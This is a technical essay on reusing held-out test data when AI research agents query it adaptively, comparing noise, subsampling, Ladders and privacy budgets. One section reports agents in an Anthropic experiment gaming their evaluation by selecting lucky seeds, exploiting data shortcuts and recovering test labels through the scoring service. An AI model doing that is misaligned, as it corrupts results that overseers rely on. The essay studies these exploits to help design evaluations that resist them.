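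The table's figures for noise come from their theorem, and those for splitting come from Hoeffding's inequality. They show how many adaptive queries an operator can answer with a 95% probability that all the answers are within 10 points of the truth.

| Held-out examples | Queries with splitting | Queries with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 6 |
| 28,000 | 70 | 70 |
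| 100,000 | 220 | about 930 |

An error of 10 points is far too large for most model comparisons. The required data grow with the inverse square of the error in both formulas, so at an error of 2 points the two methods need the same amount of data, about 700,000 examples, at 70 queries. With a holdout of 5,000 examples, neither method can guarantee useful scores over a search of several hundred experiments.

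Rogers and colleagues built an attack on the Gaussian mechanism with 5,000 examples. The typical error under this attack was within a factor of 2.5 of the largest error their analysis allows, even for 50,000 queries, so a better proof would not improve the guarantee much. For Thresholdout, the gap between the best attack and the proof was much wider and grew with the number of queries. Either Thresholdout protects much better than anyone has proved, or nobody has found the strongest attack.

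### Guess and Check

Rogers and colleagues therefore designed a method, Guess and Check, whose guarantee depends on how much the analyst actually overfits. It divides the held-out data into two parts. Any mechanism, even one without a proof behind it, can use the first part to guess a score and a margin of error. The second part is used only to check that guess. If the score on the second part is close enough to the guessed score, the analyst receives the guess and its margin. If not, the analyst receives a rounded score from the second part, and the check becomes stricter for later guesses.

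The analyst learns a new number from the second part only when a check fails, so the number of possible transcripts stays small if failures are rare. As with REUSE, the operator doesn't have to set a budget in advance.

The researchers simulated an analyst who made up to 40,000 queries, about 200 of them designed to overfit by combining earlier answers. Guess and Check beat splitting with 2,000 or more examples. When it used Gaussian noise to produce the guesses, it answered roughly 100 times as many queries as the best direct guarantee for that noise allowed. With 8,000 or more examples, using Thresholdout for the guesses raised the number by nearly another factor of 100. In one run with 30,000 examples, only four of the 40,000 checks failed.

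The stated margins are valid for any analyst, but the number of queries that can be answered with useful margins depends on how much the analyst overfits. An analyst who overfit constantly would fail more checks, and the margins would widen until they were useless. The method suits research agents, which have overfit fixed holdouts very little so far. Their operator could return ordinary scores from the first part of the holdout and use the second part to check that those scores are still accurate.

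### Random subsets in place of noise

Scoring each model on a random part of the holdout also makes the score noisy. Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that this can be enough protection by itself. For an accuracy score, the mechanism is very simple:

1. Draw w examples at random from the holdout, returning each one before drawing the next.
2. Check whether the model classifies each of them correctly.
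3. Report the fraction it gets right.

The mechanism must draw a new subset for every query. If it reused the same subset, the agent would overfit to it.

Each check uses one random example and returns one bit. Blanc shows that each bit reveals at most 4/n nats of information about the holdout. With 5,000 examples and 100 queries of 500 checks each, the agent learns at most 40 nats. Counting the possible transcripts gives a weaker limit of 622 nats, because each score can take 501 values. By a theorem of Rogers and colleagues, the 40-nat limit means that the typical (root-mean-square) overfitting gap of the agent's model is at most 6.5 points. But the scores are less precise. For a model with 90% accuracy, a score from 500 checks has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 0.4 for the full holdout.

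The number of queries again grows with n², the best possible rate. In some settings, notably when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, Blanc's theorem requires less data than the earlier mechanisms he compares it with. But the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not give the sample size at which this method would beat splitting.

Subsampling has practical advantages over added noise. It requires less computation, since each model processes only 500 examples instead of 5,000. An operator can also stop early when a model is clearly bad and save the remaining checks for later queries. Subsampling also works for answers that are not numbers, such as which of three models is best, where it is unclear what adding noise would mean.

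### Reusing medical test data

Medical test data are expensive to collect and label, so makers of diagnostic software have a strong reason to reuse them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software and in 2023 published draft guidance that would let manufacturers plan updates in advance, though each update still needs a test.

Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues studied Thresholdout as a remedy in *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (2021). They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. According to the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, the researchers repeatedly modified and retrained five types of model and tested them on the same fairly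 small dataset. With ordinary reuse, measured performance rose well above true performance. Thresholdout reduced this bias but made the reported figures more uncertain.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), a group from the FDA and the University of California, San Francisco, write in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that existing methods based on noise or coarse scores need "immensely large datasets" for their guarantees. They take a different approach, using procedures that show the developer only whether an update has passed and that limit the probability of ever approving an unacceptable one.

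A simple correction for yes-or-no answers would be very strict. Ten updates in a row allow 1,023 possible tests, depending on which earlier updates passed, so splitting a 5% error probability equally leaves only 0.005% for each. Feng and colleagues instead let the developer assign more of the 5% to the tests most likely to take place. When an update passes, its share carries over to later tests. A developer who expects every update to pass can assign the whole 5% to the first test and carry it forward, so that each update is tested at the ordinary 5% level. The first failure then ends the sequence, because no error probability remains for further tests.

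Two further procedures use the fact that successive versions of a model are similar and their test results tend to rise and fall together. In one, the developer specifies a hypothetical series of updates in advance, and the test becomes less strict the more closely the real updates resemble it. In the group's experiments, the new procedures controlled the rate of wrong approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods did.

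## Limits on queries, limits on improvements and privacy budgets

Several of the mechanisms described so far stop answering when a budget runs out, but their budgets count different things. Kaggle limits requests, Bertran and colleagues limited both requests and improvements, and Thresholdout counts only answers that cause a substantial privacy loss. An operator has to decide what a research agent's budget should count before deciding how large it should be.

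### One search in three units

Suppose an agent makes 200 queries on a holdout of 5,000 examples, and the last query brings its seventh improvement. It has then used 200 of its allowed queries and seven of its allowed improvements.

The privacy loss depends on how noisy the answers are and which ones the operator releases. With Laplace noise of scale 0.2 percentage points, each released score adds 0.1 to the privacy loss, so 200 scores add 20. The operator could instead use the sparse vector technique and release a noisy score only for improvements on the record. By the same accounting as for Thresholdout, each improvement adds 0.2 and the other queries add nothing, although the comparisons with the record need more noise than the scores do.

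| What the operator counts | Cost of a failed query | Cost of an improvement | Total for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| Reported improvements | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Privacy loss, every score released | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Privacy loss, only improvements released | 0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Limiting improvements as well as queries also lets the operator guarantee a smaller overfitting gap. If the agent gets only yes-or-no answers, a limit of 200 queries allows 2²⁰⁰ transcripts, and the gap could be as large as 11.9 points. With a limit of seven improvements as well, the formula from Bertran and colleagues gives C(199, 6), or about 80 billion, possible transcripts for the seventh improvement, and the bound on the gap falls to 5.5 points. That is not much more than the 4.7 points for 50 queries. Doubling the query budget to 400 would raise the bound to 5.9 points, whereas doubling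 the improvement budget to 14 would raise it to 7.2. An operator can therefore allow many failed experiments with little increase in the bound.

For a holdout this small, neither privacy total gives a useful guarantee. Keeping the gap below 3 points requires a total privacy loss of about 0.03. With the same noise, the operator would need about 233,000 examples to reach that total if it released only improvements, and 3.3 million if it released every score.

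Privacy loss has the advantage of reflecting how much each answer reveals, so an operator can count rough scores, precise scores and answers to other kinds of question against a single budget. A request limit counts a yes-or-no answer the same as an accuracy reported to five decimal places.

### How privacy loss adds up

The total of 20 comes from basic composition, which simply adds the losses, so k answers with a loss of ε₀ each cost kε₀. Advanced composition gives a smaller total for long searches, but it needs the looser definition of differential privacy, the one with δ. In the version that Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) give in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, the total is

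ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1)

The saving comes from evidence in different answers partly cancelling out. Each noisy answer is weak evidence about whether a particular example is in the holdout. Because of the noise, some answers suggest that the example is there and others suggest that it isn't. Basic composition ignores this and assumes that every answer supports the same conclusion as strongly as possible. The total evidence moves like a random walk, with swings that grow as √k and give the first term. The second term comes from a slow drift towards the correct conclusion, of about ε₀²/2 per answer.

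For a loss of 0.1 per answer and δ = 0.00001, the totals are as follows.

| Noisy scores released | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 20.2 |

Basic composition is better for up to about 25 answers. After that, the advantage of advanced composition grows steadily.

### Filters and odometers

The advanced formula assumes that the operator fixes the number of answers and the privacy loss of each one before the search. A research agent may not be able to plan that far ahead. It might accept rough scores while it tries large changes, ask for a precise score when two models are close, and stop when it reaches a target.

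*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) proposed two tools for this situation. A privacy filter stops the interaction before the total privacy loss exceeds a budget chosen in advance. A privacy odometer needs no budget and reports, after each answer, an upper limit on the loss so far.

With basic composition, both tools only have to add up the losses. Rogers and colleagues show that the advanced formula can give a result that is too low if it is filled in with the losses the agent has actually incurred. The formula allows for an unlucky run of answers by a point in the search that is fixed in advance, but an agent that decides when to stop after seeing the answers can stop just when the loss is unusually high. Recalculating the one-bit mechanism's intervals after a search has ended is a similar mistake.

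The filter in the 2016 paper was valid but had large constants. Whitehouse and colleagues later removed nearly all of this extra cost. Their filter allows another answer only if

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ² ≤ ε

where ε is the budget and the sums include the answer that the agent is about to receive. The agent may choose each εᵢ in the light of everything it has seen.

The total privacy loss depends only on the sum of the squared losses from each score. A budget of 7.8 with δ = 0.00001 allows a sum of about 2, enough for 200 scores with a loss of 0.1 each. Suppose the agent starts with 100 rougher scores, with a noise scale of 0.4 points and a loss of 0.05 each. These use 100 × 0.0025, or 0.25, of the sum. The remaining 1.75 allows 175 scores at the original precision or 43 with half as much noise, because halving the noise quadruples the squared loss.

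An odometer cannot be quite as tight as a filter, because its limit has to hold at every moment of the search and not just when the budget runs out. Rogers and colleagues prove that some extra looseness is unavoidable, but their odometer is looser than the advanced formula by a factor of at most order √(log log n), which grows very slowly with the holdout size n. Whitehouse and colleagues offer some odometers that are tightest at a point the operator chooses in advance and others that stay fairly tight throughout. An odometer therefore suits an open-ended search, while a filter is better if the operator can commit to a total.

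Exact accounting methods track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of one number per answer, so they waste less of the budget, but they can go wrong when the agent chooses its queries in response to earlier answers. In *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter using these methods keeps to every possible budget only if, of any two combinations of permitted queries, one reveals at least as much as the other in every respect. Answers with Gaussian noise meet this condition, but most mixtures of different mechanisms do not. An agent that switches between the mechanisms in such a mixture in response to the answers can exceed the budget. For the most widely used version of the filter, Regehr and colleagues show that the excess is at most a polylogarithmic factor.

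### Releasing only the best of many runs

When an agent wants the best of 200 settings, a program can score them all with noise and return only the winner. The privacy loss can be far smaller than if the agent saw all 200 scores.

This works only if the number of runs is random. Papernot and Steinke (2021) explain in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that with a fixed number of runs, the privacy loss can be as high as if the program had released every result. Suppose each run either succeeds or fails, and swapping one holdout example makes failure e^0.1 times as likely. The best of 200 runs is a failure only if all 200 fail, and the swap makes that e^20 times as likely. If the number of runs is random, a failure more often comes from a short search, so it reveals much less.

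The remaining privacy loss depends on how the program draws the number of runs. With a geometric distribution, the privacy loss from reporting the winner is at most three times that of a single run, a result that Papernot and Steinke credit to earlier work by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar. With a logarithmic distribution, it is at most twice that of a single run. Neither limit depends on the average number of runs. If one noisy score has a privacy loss of 0.1 and the program averages 200 runs, reporting the best score has a privacy loss of at most 0.3 with the geometric distribution or 0.2 with the logarithmic one. Reporting all the scores would have a privacy loss of 20 under basic composition or 7.8 under advanced composition.

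The logarithmic distribution gives a smaller privacy loss than the geometric distribution, but it is more likely to produce very few runs. With an average of 200 runs, it has a 40% chance of producing ten or fewer, compared with 5% for the geometric distribution. In an experiment with a classifier of handwritten digits, Papernot and Steinke got the best accuracy for a given privacy loss from a Poisson distribution, which rarely produces a number of runs far from its average. However, the Poisson distribution's guarantee uses a looser definition of privacy.

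Noise also inflates the winner's score. At a noise scale of 0.2 percentage points, it adds about one point to the highest score among 200 equally good models. Scoring the winner again with new noise uses another 0.1 of the privacy budget and removes this inflation, but not the error due to luck with the holdout examples.

For research agents, the main limitation is that the proof covers only random search. The program draws settings from a fixed list, and the result of one run may not affect the next. An agent could still use the method in batches by writing a list of candidates, receiving the best one, and using that result to write the next list. If the number of runs in each batch follows a geometric distribution with an average of 20, ten batches would have a total privacy loss of at most 3 under basic composition. The agent would not see scores within a batch, so it would not learn if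 a whole group of settings had failed.

### Submission limits in current contests

Public contests mostly limit the number of submissions. According to Packt's guide to Kaggle, each competition's rules set how many submissions a team can make per day and how many final solutions it can choose. The Pokémon Company's *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?* says each team could make five submissions per day in a summer 2026 Kaggle contest where programs played a trading card game against each other. Over two months, that came to about 310 submissions per team. A daily limit slows a search, but the total number of submissions allowed keeps growing until the contest closes.

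Organisers also change these limits. On AIcrowd, another contest site, the 2026 announcement *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* cut the limit from 50 submissions per team per day to 10.

ARC Prize, which runs contests on a series of abstract reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, combines a daily submission limit with other protections. During its 2025 contest, it showed teams their scores on a semi-private set. It scored the private set only once, after the contest closed, and teams had to publish their solutions before receiving those final scores. ARC Prize also changed how Kaggle reported scores, to reduce data mining and overfitting. The 2026 rules again require entrants to publish before seeing their official private scores.

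*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team in just over seven months. One submission a day would have allowed each team more than 200, so the daily limit did little to restrict the average team's total. For the 2026 contest on interactive games, ARC Prize supplies a kit that lets entrants test a program on the available games in seconds. Its guide describes submitting to Kaggle as "the deliberate moment you spend a daily submission". Entrants can therefore do most of their searching on their own computers and save submissions for promising programs.

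Experiments with agents use similar limits. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), agents that write game-playing programs receive 128 small matches and 16 full evaluations to use as they like. A small match gives a detailed replay against an opponent the agent chooses. A full evaluation gives a rating, a rank and a result against every opponent in the pool. The two kinds of request are not interchangeable, so each has its own limit, but neither limit measures how much an answer reveals.

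The operator also has to enforce the limit outside the agent. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), the prompt included the number of experiments a coding agent had left and a request to stop when none remained. This was only a soft limit, and the number of experiments the agent ran varied.

### Anthropic's experiment with unlimited submissions

The most direct evidence on whether request limits restrain research agents comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project that Wen, Qiu and colleagues published in April 2026. They gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

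The weak teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student about 4 billion. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, where 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher and 1 means that it did as well as a student trained on correct labels. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without the correct labels. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service, which returned the performance gap recovered.

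On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, the agents reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

The 0.97 is a score on a queried holdout, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, so some of it may be overfitting. It cannot all be overfitting, because the best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets after the researchers retuned its settings without changing the method itself. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. A third, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, gained only 0.5 points when the researchers tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn good enough signals from the larger model. The size of the agents'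 lead over the human baseline on new data is uncertain.

The agents also gamed the evaluation in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, such as choosing lucky random seeds. An agent trained the same model many times with different seeds, kept the best-scoring one, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Part of the score reflects luck with the test examples. Some of the gain may have been real, since training runs differ in quality, but a gain from one lucky run does not show that the method is better.

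Other agents found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, the researchers had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. The agents grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote and ran tests on the solutions, which gave them labels without help from the weak teacher. In some cases, agents used the scoring service to recover correct test labels.

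Wen and colleagues report that only extremely strict submission limits, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work, suppressed this behaviour. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. The researchers do not report how often each trick occurred at different limits, and the finding comes from a single research problem.

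### Why careful agents get around a request limit

This result is plausible because the error from selecting the best score grows slowly with the number of scores. In the earlier example of equally accurate models scored on 5,000 examples, the best of 1,000 scores was about 1.4 points too high on average. The best of ten would still be about 0.7 points too high. An operator who cuts submissions by 99% therefore removes only about half of this error.

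A request limit also doesn't account for how much information each answer contains. Ten exact scores on 5,000 examples allow 5,001¹⁰ transcripts and, in the worst case, an overfitting gap of 9.4 points, compared with 5.5 points for the search with 200 yes-or-no answers and seven improvements. Ordinary searches overfit far less than this because most of their queries are routine, and many test ideas that were never likely to work. An agent with few submissions has a reason to drop those queries first. It can compare models by other means, discard the weak ones and submit only when the answer will settle something, so the queries that remain under the limit are the most informative ones.

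Limits on improvements or privacy loss avoid this problem because their guarantees hold even if the agent makes the best possible use of every answer, so more careful planning cannot widen the gap beyond the guaranteed limit.

However, no limit would have stopped the data shortcuts, because like other exploits they need at most one query. They also work on new examples from the same source, so the overfitting gap can be zero. In the Anthropic experiment, methods based on these shortcuts even passed the tests on harder or differently sourced problems that were meant to catch them. Wen and colleagues recommend giving agents several datasets during the search and then testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

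## One budget shared by many parallel agents

A query limit for each agent works as intended only if the agents don't share their results. Agents in a team usually share them through a forum, a code store or a leaderboard, so one agent's next model can depend on scores that the others received. The team then acts as a single adaptive analyst, and each agent's query limit understates how heavily the team uses the holdout.

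In the boosting attack, one agent with 1,000 exact scores on 5,000 coin-flip labels can raise its apparent accuracy to about 60%. If nine agents with 1,000 scores each post their lists of guessed labels, with the scores, on a forum, any of them can take a majority vote among all the lists that beat 50%. That vote scores about 78%, although no agent has gone much beyond its own limit.

### How research agents share results

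The nine agents in the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues posted their findings to a forum and uploaded snapshots of their code for the others to download. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave five agents a forum and a leaderboard that ranked every method by score, and each agent read the leaderboard before proposing its next method. Chen and colleagues point out that the winner's score is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150. If all the methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best of 30 scores from one agent would be about 2.0 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 150 about 2.6.

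Agents can share trained models as well as ideas. In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four agents trained a small language model for 104 hours. They requested 255 full evaluations on one development suite, read each other's results and fetched each other's models 57 times. After hour 21, every new best model combined the training of several agents. The final model was an average of two agents' models, and all four agents had contributed to its training. Counting only one agent's evaluations, about 64 on average, would therefore miss most of the feedback that shaped the final model.

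The final model roughly matched the developer's own release on both the development suite and a second suite that the agents did not know about, which is evidence against severe overfitting. However, several tasks in the second suite came from a different source, a later period or types of problem that the agents had not seen, so the difference between its scores on the two suites does not measure the overfitting gap.

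### Many accounts on the Ladder

The original guarantee for the Ladder assumes that each participant has one account. Zheng extended it to a participant who has M accounts, each with its own Ladder, and who chooses each model and the account to submit it from based on all earlier answers.

With step size η and k submissions, one Ladder's answers take about log₂(k)/η bits to describe, so the answers of M Ladders take about M·log₂(k)/η bits. The number of submissions enters only through its logarithm, but the number of accounts multiplies the whole description. Zheng concludes that an error of ε requires a holdout of order

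M · log k / ε³

The amount of data needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of accounts. For 450 submissions and an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% probability, Zheng's formula requires about 117,000 examples with one account and 988,000 with nine. If the holdout stays the same size, going from one account to nine roughly doubles the error.

This is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that an attacker with a few accounts can reach it. In the extreme case, a participant opens a new account for every submission and sees every score, because a Ladder always reports an account's first score. The boosting attack then works as it does on an ordinary leaderboard. An operator could accidentally create the same situation by starting a new agent with a new Ladder for each idea while all the agents read the same forum.

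Zheng also found an attack on leaderboards that hide scores but show exact ranks. The attacker submits a random list of labels from one account, then changes one label and submits the new list from a second account. The ranks show which list is better and so reveal the correct label. The attacker then changes another label in the better list and submits the result from the lower-ranked account. Each submission reveals roughly one label, so about 5,000 submissions are enough for a perfect score on 5,000 examples. To prevent this, a leaderboard must show close scores as ties.

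### Nine agents on one holdout

The counting formula from Bertran and colleagues also applies to a team of agents. Suppose nine agents each make 50 queries on a holdout of 5,000 examples and receive one-bit answers. Each Ladder stops after seven improvements, and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability.

| Arrangement | Possible transcripts | Half-width (points) | Examples needed for 4.7 points |
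|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 4.7 | 5,000 |
| Nine agents with their own Ladders, no sharing | 1.4 × 10⁷ for each agent | 4.9 | 5,500 |
| Nine agents on one common Ladder | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 6.0 | 8,100 |
| Nine agents with their own Ladders, answers shared | 7 × 10⁶⁴ | 12.5 | 35,000 |

If the agents never communicate, each agent's models depend only on the answers it receives, so one agent's seventh improvement can still occur in C(49, 6) ways. The operator then has to divide the 5% failure probability among nine agents, which adds only 0.2 points.

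On a shared Ladder, a model must beat the best score that any agent has achieved. The team makes 450 queries but gets only seven improvements in total, so the count is C(449, 6). The logarithm in the formula rises from 22.1 to 35.7, and the half-width rises from 4.7 to 6.0 points.

If each agent has its own Ladder but all nine share a forum, any model can depend on all nine sets of answers. Each agent's row of 50 answers can hold between one and seven improvements, which allows about 16.1 million possible rows. The team can therefore produce 16.1 million to the ninth power transcripts, each with nine winning models, and the half-width is 12.5 points. An operator who treated the nine Ladders as separate would report a half-width of 4.9 points.

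Splitting the holdout would not solve the problem. If each agent had its own 555 examples, the half-width would be 14.8 points.

These figures are for a fixed order of turns, but the proof also covers other orders if each transcript determines which agent submits next and what it submits. A rule that chooses the next agent from earlier answers meets this condition. So does a queue ordered by training time, as long as the holdout affects training times only through the answers. The count is no longer valid if the operator moves an agent forward in the queue because of a score the agents have not seen. As with a single agent, the operator must fix the budgets in advance, and the agents must get no information about the holdout except through the answers.

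The agents can also work in rounds. The operator collects one model from each agent, scores all nine and announces only which of them, if any, set a new record. Each round uses at most one improvement, even if several agents beat the old record. With 50 rounds, the half-width is 6.1 points.

### Real progress below the record

The common Ladder gives a much better guarantee than nine Ladders with shared answers, but it hides real progress by agents that are behind. Suppose the record is 92%, and an agent with a new type of network improves from 84% to 90% in four steps. Its own Ladder would report each step as an improvement, but the common Ladder returns "not improved" every time, so the agent cannot tell that the new approach is getting better. One agent can also end the search for everyone by making seven small gains.

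Versions that don't set a new record sometimes lead to better ones later. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions. Over 80 iterations, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Performance dropped twice along the line of versions that led to the best one, so a search that built only on record holders would not have followed that line. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) makes the related point that a self-modifying agent's own score can differ from how well its descendants perform.

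Weaker models can also be useful when averaged with others. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a single agent's training reached a score of 61.7, and averaging models from several agents raised it to 65.5. If the agents had shared one Ladder, they would have had no score for any model that did not set a team record, which would have made it harder to choose which models to average.

How much a team loses when it neglects weaker branches probably depends on the problem. Wen and colleagues found that agents improved faster and reached a higher score when each started with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas. Chen and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from giving five agents different directions written by human researchers. Detailed scores do not always prevent agents from dropping a branch. The agents in the Athanor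 experiment could see every score, yet they dropped two alternative lines of work after one round of experiments each.

An operator can lessen this drawback by letting agents track their own progress on examples set aside from the training data and using the common Ladder only to test for team records. Alternatively, the operator can give each of the nine agents its own very small Ladder. If each agent may receive one improvement after its first model, each Ladder has only 50 possible rows, and the half-width with shared answers is 6.4 points, not much more than on the common Ladder. Allowing each agent a second improvement raises the half-width to 8.4 points.

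Bertran and colleagues ran their agents one at a time. Nobody appears to have tested a single shared Ladder, or a set of small private ones, on a team of research agents.

### One ledger for the whole team

If the agents receive noisy scores, the operator can measure the team's use of the holdout by its total privacy loss. Recording every score in a single ledger gives a tighter total than keeping a separate ledger for each agent. For example, if nine agents each receive 200 scores with a privacy loss of 0.1 per score, advanced composition gives a total of 7.8 for each agent, or 70 for the team. The same formula gives 29 when applied to all 1,800 scores together. Both team totals are far too high to guarantee anything for 5,000 examples, but a single ledger also gives a lower total when the losses are small.

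*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a system that lets outside analysts query data about LinkedIn's members. Each analyst has a separate budget, on the assumption that analysts do not pool their answers. The paper also mentions a variant in which all analysts from one company share a budget. That would suit a team of research agents better, since the agents use a forum to pool what they learn.

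*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) combines individual and shared limits on privacy loss. It records this loss in a table with a row for each analyst and a column for each summary of the data that analysts can query. The administrator can limit the loss in any row, any column and the whole table. If all the analysts pool their answers, their joint privacy loss is at least the largest individual loss and at most the sum of the individual losses.

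Zhang and He keep it at the lower end by deriving related answers from one another. Their system first computes a noisy answer for the whole group, then adds more noise to it for analysts with less access. Pooling these answers reveals no more than the first answer alone. An operator of research agents can do something similar by storing the first noisy score for each model and returning it whenever any agent submits that model again. Each new model still needs its own entry in the ledger.

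### Queries that overlap in time

Running agents in parallel raises the question of whether the older rules for adding up privacy losses apply to noisy Ladders. Those rules covered mechanisms that answer once, or that finish before the next one starts. A noisy Ladder keeps a hidden noisy threshold from one query to the next. If each agent has its own Ladder, a query to one can depend on answers from eight others that are still running. This kind of overlap can cause problems in cryptography, where some protocols that are safe on their own leak secrets when several copies run at the same time.

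Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that this does not happen with the strict definition of differential privacy, the one without δ. Consider two holdouts that differ in one example. Vadhan and Wang show that a program can imitate a mechanism with privacy loss ε after receiving a single noisy bit about which holdout is the real one. The bit is right with probability

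e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

For a noisy Ladder with a privacy loss of 1.4, this is 80%. Nine such Ladders therefore reveal no more about the example than nine noisy bits. The order of the agents' queries cannot change what those bits reveal, so the usual formulas apply. By basic composition, the nine Ladders have a total privacy loss of at most 12.6. One noisy Ladder shared by the whole team, with seven improvements in total, would have a loss of 1.4.

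For the looser definition with δ, Vadhan and Wang could prove only a weaker result, which later researchers improved to match the usual formulas. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) then extended the theory to privacy filters and odometers. Agents may start new mechanisms during the search and choose each one's privacy loss based on earlier answers. The ledger deducts a mechanism's whole loss when an agent launches it, so later queries to that mechanism need no further entries.

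### Dividing the budget among agents

A ledger shows how much budget remains but not which agent should get it. Engineers have worked on this problem for companies that train many models on the same private data. *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) describes Sage, a system that divides incoming data into blocks, such as one day's records, and keeps a separate account for each block. Sage retires a block when its privacy loss reaches a ceiling. New blocks arrive with an unused budget, so training can continue indefinitely if data arrive fast enough. A queried holdout would need a steady supply of newly labelled examples to work the same way.

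Sage left open how to divide a block's budget among competing jobs. In Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, a follow-up from an overlapping group, the answer is PrivateKube, an extension of the Kubernetes software that allocates processors and memory in data centres. A processor becomes available again when a job ends, but a spent privacy budget does not. PrivateKube therefore releases the budget gradually:

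1. Divide each block's budget by N, the number of jobs it should serve, to get a fair share. At the start, lock the whole budget.
2. When a new job requests part of a block's budget, unlock one fair share of that block.
3. Rank the waiting jobs by the largest fraction of any block's budget that they request, with the smallest first.
4. Go down the list and grant each request in full if enough unlocked budget remains. Otherwise, leave the job waiting.

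Luo and colleagues prove that any of the first N jobs gets its budget immediately if it requests no more than a fair share. Requesting more than it needs does not help a job, because a larger request moves it down the list. With N set to nine, each research agent could claim a ninth of the budget immediately. An agent that needed more for a precise comparison would have to wait until others left part of their shares unused.

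PrivateKube also prevents two jobs from spending the same budget at the same time. It reserves the budget before a job reads the data and records it as spent before the result leaves the system. In tests on training jobs that used Amazon reviews, it granted more requests than simpler rules, but with a small delay.

Fair division can waste budget. *DPack* (2022) instead tries to grant as many requests as possible, which is a version of the knapsack problem, a hard packing problem. Suppose there are ten blocks with a budget of 1 each. One job needs 0.5 from every block, and ten others need 0.6 from one block each. PrivateKube's rule ranks the first job highest because its largest request from any block is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the others. Granting it leaves 0.5 in every block, which is too little for any of the other ten jobs. A scheduler that maximises the number of granted requests would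 refuse the first job and grant the other ten.

Engineers designed these ledgers and schedulers for database analysts and training jobs, and nobody appears to have tried them with research agents. PrivateKube relies on the programs it serves to stay within the budget it grants them. With agents that may game their evaluation, the evaluation server would have to enforce the limits itself.

Companies want to treat competing teams fairly or complete as many jobs as possible, whereas the operator of a team of agents wants one good model. A guaranteed share for each agent could still help by keeping weaker branches of the search going. To use the budget where it would improve the final model most, a scheduler would need an estimate of how much each score would help the search.

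## What coarse and noisy scores cost the search

To divide a budget well, an operator needs to know how much a score helps the search, and so how much the agent loses when scores become coarser or noisier. Three measures of this loss are the extra experiments the agent needs to reach the same result, the drop in the final model's quality after the same number of experiments, and the share of candidates the agent misranks. These measures can disagree, because swapping two nearly equal models hardly affects the final model, while one wrong decision early on can rule out the best approach.

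### Comparing models with noisy scores

Suppose model A is truly 0.5 percentage points more accurate than model B, and the noise the operator adds to each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the two scores is then 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points. Model A gets the higher score with probability

Φ(0.5/1.41) = Φ(0.35) = 64%

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A coin flip would be right 50% of the time.

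If the agent can request m scores for each model and average them, the probability rises to Φ(0.5·√m/1.41). To reach 95%, the number in brackets must be at least 1.645, which takes 22 scores per model, or 44 in all. The number of scores needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

| True gap (points) | One comparison is right | Scores per model for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 2 |
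| 1 | 76% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 22 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 136 |

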